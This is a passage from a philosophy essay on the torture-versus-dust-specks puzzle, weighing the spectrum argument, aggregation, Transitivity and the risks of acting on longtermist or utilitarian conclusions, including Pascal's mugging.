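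Huemer's *Revisionary Intuitionism* describes a conflict in which the principle looks stronger. Most people think it's seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond, but not seriously wrong to give nothing to charities that could save people just as cheaply. They also think that how conspicuous a person's misfortune is makes no moral difference. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we react differently to the two cases only because the drowning child is more conspicuous. If they're right, it seems more reasonable to change our minds about one of the cases than to decide that conspicuousness matters.

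It's less clear which side relies on general principles in the dust-speck case. The claim that no number of specks is as bad as the torture is also general, since it covers infinitely many cases, one for each number of specks. And Replacement gets much of its appeal from thinking about particular people in particular baths.

### Ten thousand nearly certain steps

A critic can use similar arithmetic against the spectrum argument. The hot-water example has 10,000 steps. If each of them were independently 99.99 per cent likely to be right, the probability that they were all right would be

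0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Someone could therefore be almost certain of every step and still think the argument probably contains a mistake. Small changes in confidence in each step make a large difference. At 99.999 per cent, the probability that every step is correct is about 90 per cent, but at 99.9 per cent it is less than one in 20,000.

But the steps are not independent. People accept the step from 163.27 degrees to 163.26 for the same reason they accept the others, which is that a hundredth of a degree can't matter more than a hundredfold increase in victims. If that reason is good at one temperature, it is very likely to be good at the next. If we are 95 per cent sure that it's good at every temperature, we should be at least 95 per cent sure that all the steps are right, whether there are ten or 10,000. Transitivity is also a single principle, so using it thousands of times doesn't add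 thousands of separate risks.

Connections between the steps can also weaken the argument. Imagine someone who is certain that exactly one of 10,000 steps is wrong but has no idea which. She thinks each step is 99.99 per cent likely to be right, and that there is no chance that all of them are. People who accept Transitivity and are convinced that no number of specks is as bad as the torture are in a similar position. They think some step must be wrong, and they aren't surprised that they can't find it.

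Being 99.99 per cent sure of each step is compatible with almost any view of the whole argument. Confidence in the whole depends on how good the general reason for accepting the steps is. For a step to fail, a barely cooler bath would have to make up for any increase in the number of victims, and critics have found it hard to explain why that would happen at one temperature and not at another. Someone who finds this difficulty persuasive can be nearly as confident of the whole series as of a single step, but it won't move someone who was already certain that there's a break.

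Shortening the series doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a chain like Norcross's, from death through injuries to headaches, has ten links. Adjacent harms in it differ more than neighbouring baths do, so each link is easier to doubt. If each link independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 60 per cent chance.

### Whether everyone's problem is equally bad

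Bentham's Bulldog says that every answer to the puzzle involves accepting something weird. The main answers have these costs:

| Answer | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the outweighing claim | Enough momentary irritations are worse than fifty years of torture |
| Deny Replacement | At some point, making a pain imperceptibly milder matters more than inflicting it on a googolplex times as many people |
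| Deny Transitivity | Things can get worse at every step without being worse at the end than at the start |
| Bound the total | How bad a harm is depends on how many strangers suffer elsewhere |
| Limit aggregation | Adding the same people to both sides can reverse the right choice |

Bounding the total is one way to deny Replacement, so it has the drawbacks of both answers. If limiting aggregation is only a rule about whom to help, it need not conflict with the claim that many small harms outweigh a great one.

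People who reject adding up harms across individuals also have a bullet to bite. In *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022), a blogger replying to Karnofsky argues that only individuals suffer, so it makes no sense to add up suffering that nobody experiences as a whole. He concedes that his view has counterintuitive results, such as not valuing a larger number of happy people over a smaller one. He would also have to explain in some other way why two tortures are worse than one, and answer the spectrum argument, which doesn't depend on a total.

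Every view has a problem, but the problems may not be equally bad. The spectrum argument shows that at least one of three claims is false, but not that all three are equally doubtful. Similarly, if three witnesses contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but we may still have good reason to trust one more than the others.

One way to compare these options is by how many other judgments each would change. Giving up Transitivity would affect comparisons of every kind, including many that have nothing to do with pain. Accepting the outweighing claim mainly changes our judgments about enormous crowds. The same is true of accepting a bound, if it's high enough, because the badness of each new harm would then barely fall until the crowds were enormous. Someone who excuses the outweighing claim because such crowds never exist should excuse a high bound for the same reason.

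We can also ask whether there's a good explanation of why a false claim would seem true. People who accept the outweighing claim can say that large numbers are hard to imagine. People who deny Replacement have to explain why it seems true at every step of the hot-water example if it fails at one of them. They can say that we are bad at noticing small differences, but here we know the difference is small because we've been told its size.

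On both tests, the outweighing claim seems easier to accept than Smart's conclusion about the sheriff. Smart needed a complete moral theory to reach his conclusion, and his critics could avoid it by saying that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, without denying that hundreds of deaths are worse than one. Someone who rejects the outweighing claim has to give up something closer to common sense.

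A person can accept one of these answers without being certain of it. Dagher defends bounded aggregation, but in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* he gives the rival additive view about a 0.4 chance of being right. Biting the bullet is reasonable for someone who has looked at the alternatives and finds it easier to believe that the intuition about the specks is mistaken than that one of the premises is false. Someone who finds the opposite easier to believe can reasonably reject a premise, but she should say which one.

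### Accepting the claim without acting on it

Torres's more serious worry is about what people will do if they accept longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres thinks it is dangerous to combine a vision of an almost infinitely valuable future with utilitarian thinking in which the ends can justify the means (Taipei Times, 2023). Dust specks raise the same worry, because a large enough number of small harms can seem to justify anything done to prevent them.

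*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres treats academic papers as if they were advice about everyday life. If we read other philosophy that way, we would have to worry that professors who discuss trolley problems might act them out. Brennan argues similarly in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that philosophers use repugnant examples like the dust specks to find where our intuitions and principles conflict, and that nobody will ever be able to put dust in the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe.

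Brennan also cites studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggesting that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. But Brennan grants that some of the people Torres criticises do act on some of their conclusions, and that the danger comes from this. People in these circles talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point. Brennan thinks this makes sense because human reasoning is fallible, and someone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to get off.

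Some invented numbers show how strong this point is. Suppose that torturing someone would be for the best on one occasion in a million, and that officials always recognise such an occasion but wrongly conclude that it would be for the best on one in a thousand of the others. In a million occasions, they will decide to torture correctly once and mistakenly about a thousand times. An official who concludes that she should torture someone is therefore almost certainly wrong, even though her judgement is 99.9 per cent reliable.

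Rules without exceptions also leave governments no loopholes. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky observes that a government will take full advantage of any loophole that lets it legally commit torture. He uses this to explain why people talk as if some values could never be traded for others, though he doesn't think it shows that they really can't be. But it is also a good reason to keep an absolute rule against torture. One of his readers asked whether officially approving a single torture would lead to others. A real government couldn't rule out such consequences, as the thought experiment does.

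Karnofsky's utilitarian similarly thinks that any wrong could in principle be justified if it helped enough people, but he recommends against reasoning this way in practice, at least in complicated situations. We may never be able to work out all the consequences of our actions, so we need rules of thumb such as not lying. A deontologist who accepts the outweighing claim has a simpler reason for restraint, since he thinks torture can be wrong even when it prevents something worse.

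A utilitarian who multiplies every number by its probability can't rely on fallibility alone to rule out torture. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that torturing someone would prevent 3^^^3 specks, the expected number of specks prevented is still unimaginably large. Philosophers call arguments of this kind Pascal's mugging, after a case in which a stranger backs a demand by promising or threatening enormous but very unlikely consequences. Brennan says most people who discuss such arguments treat them as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions. The chance that torturing someone would cause 3^^^3 specks might cancel out the chance that it would prevent them, but, as with Dagher's fanciful risks, only if the two chances are exactly equal. So a utilitarian who wants a firm ban on torture also needs a reason not to act on tiny differences between such chances.
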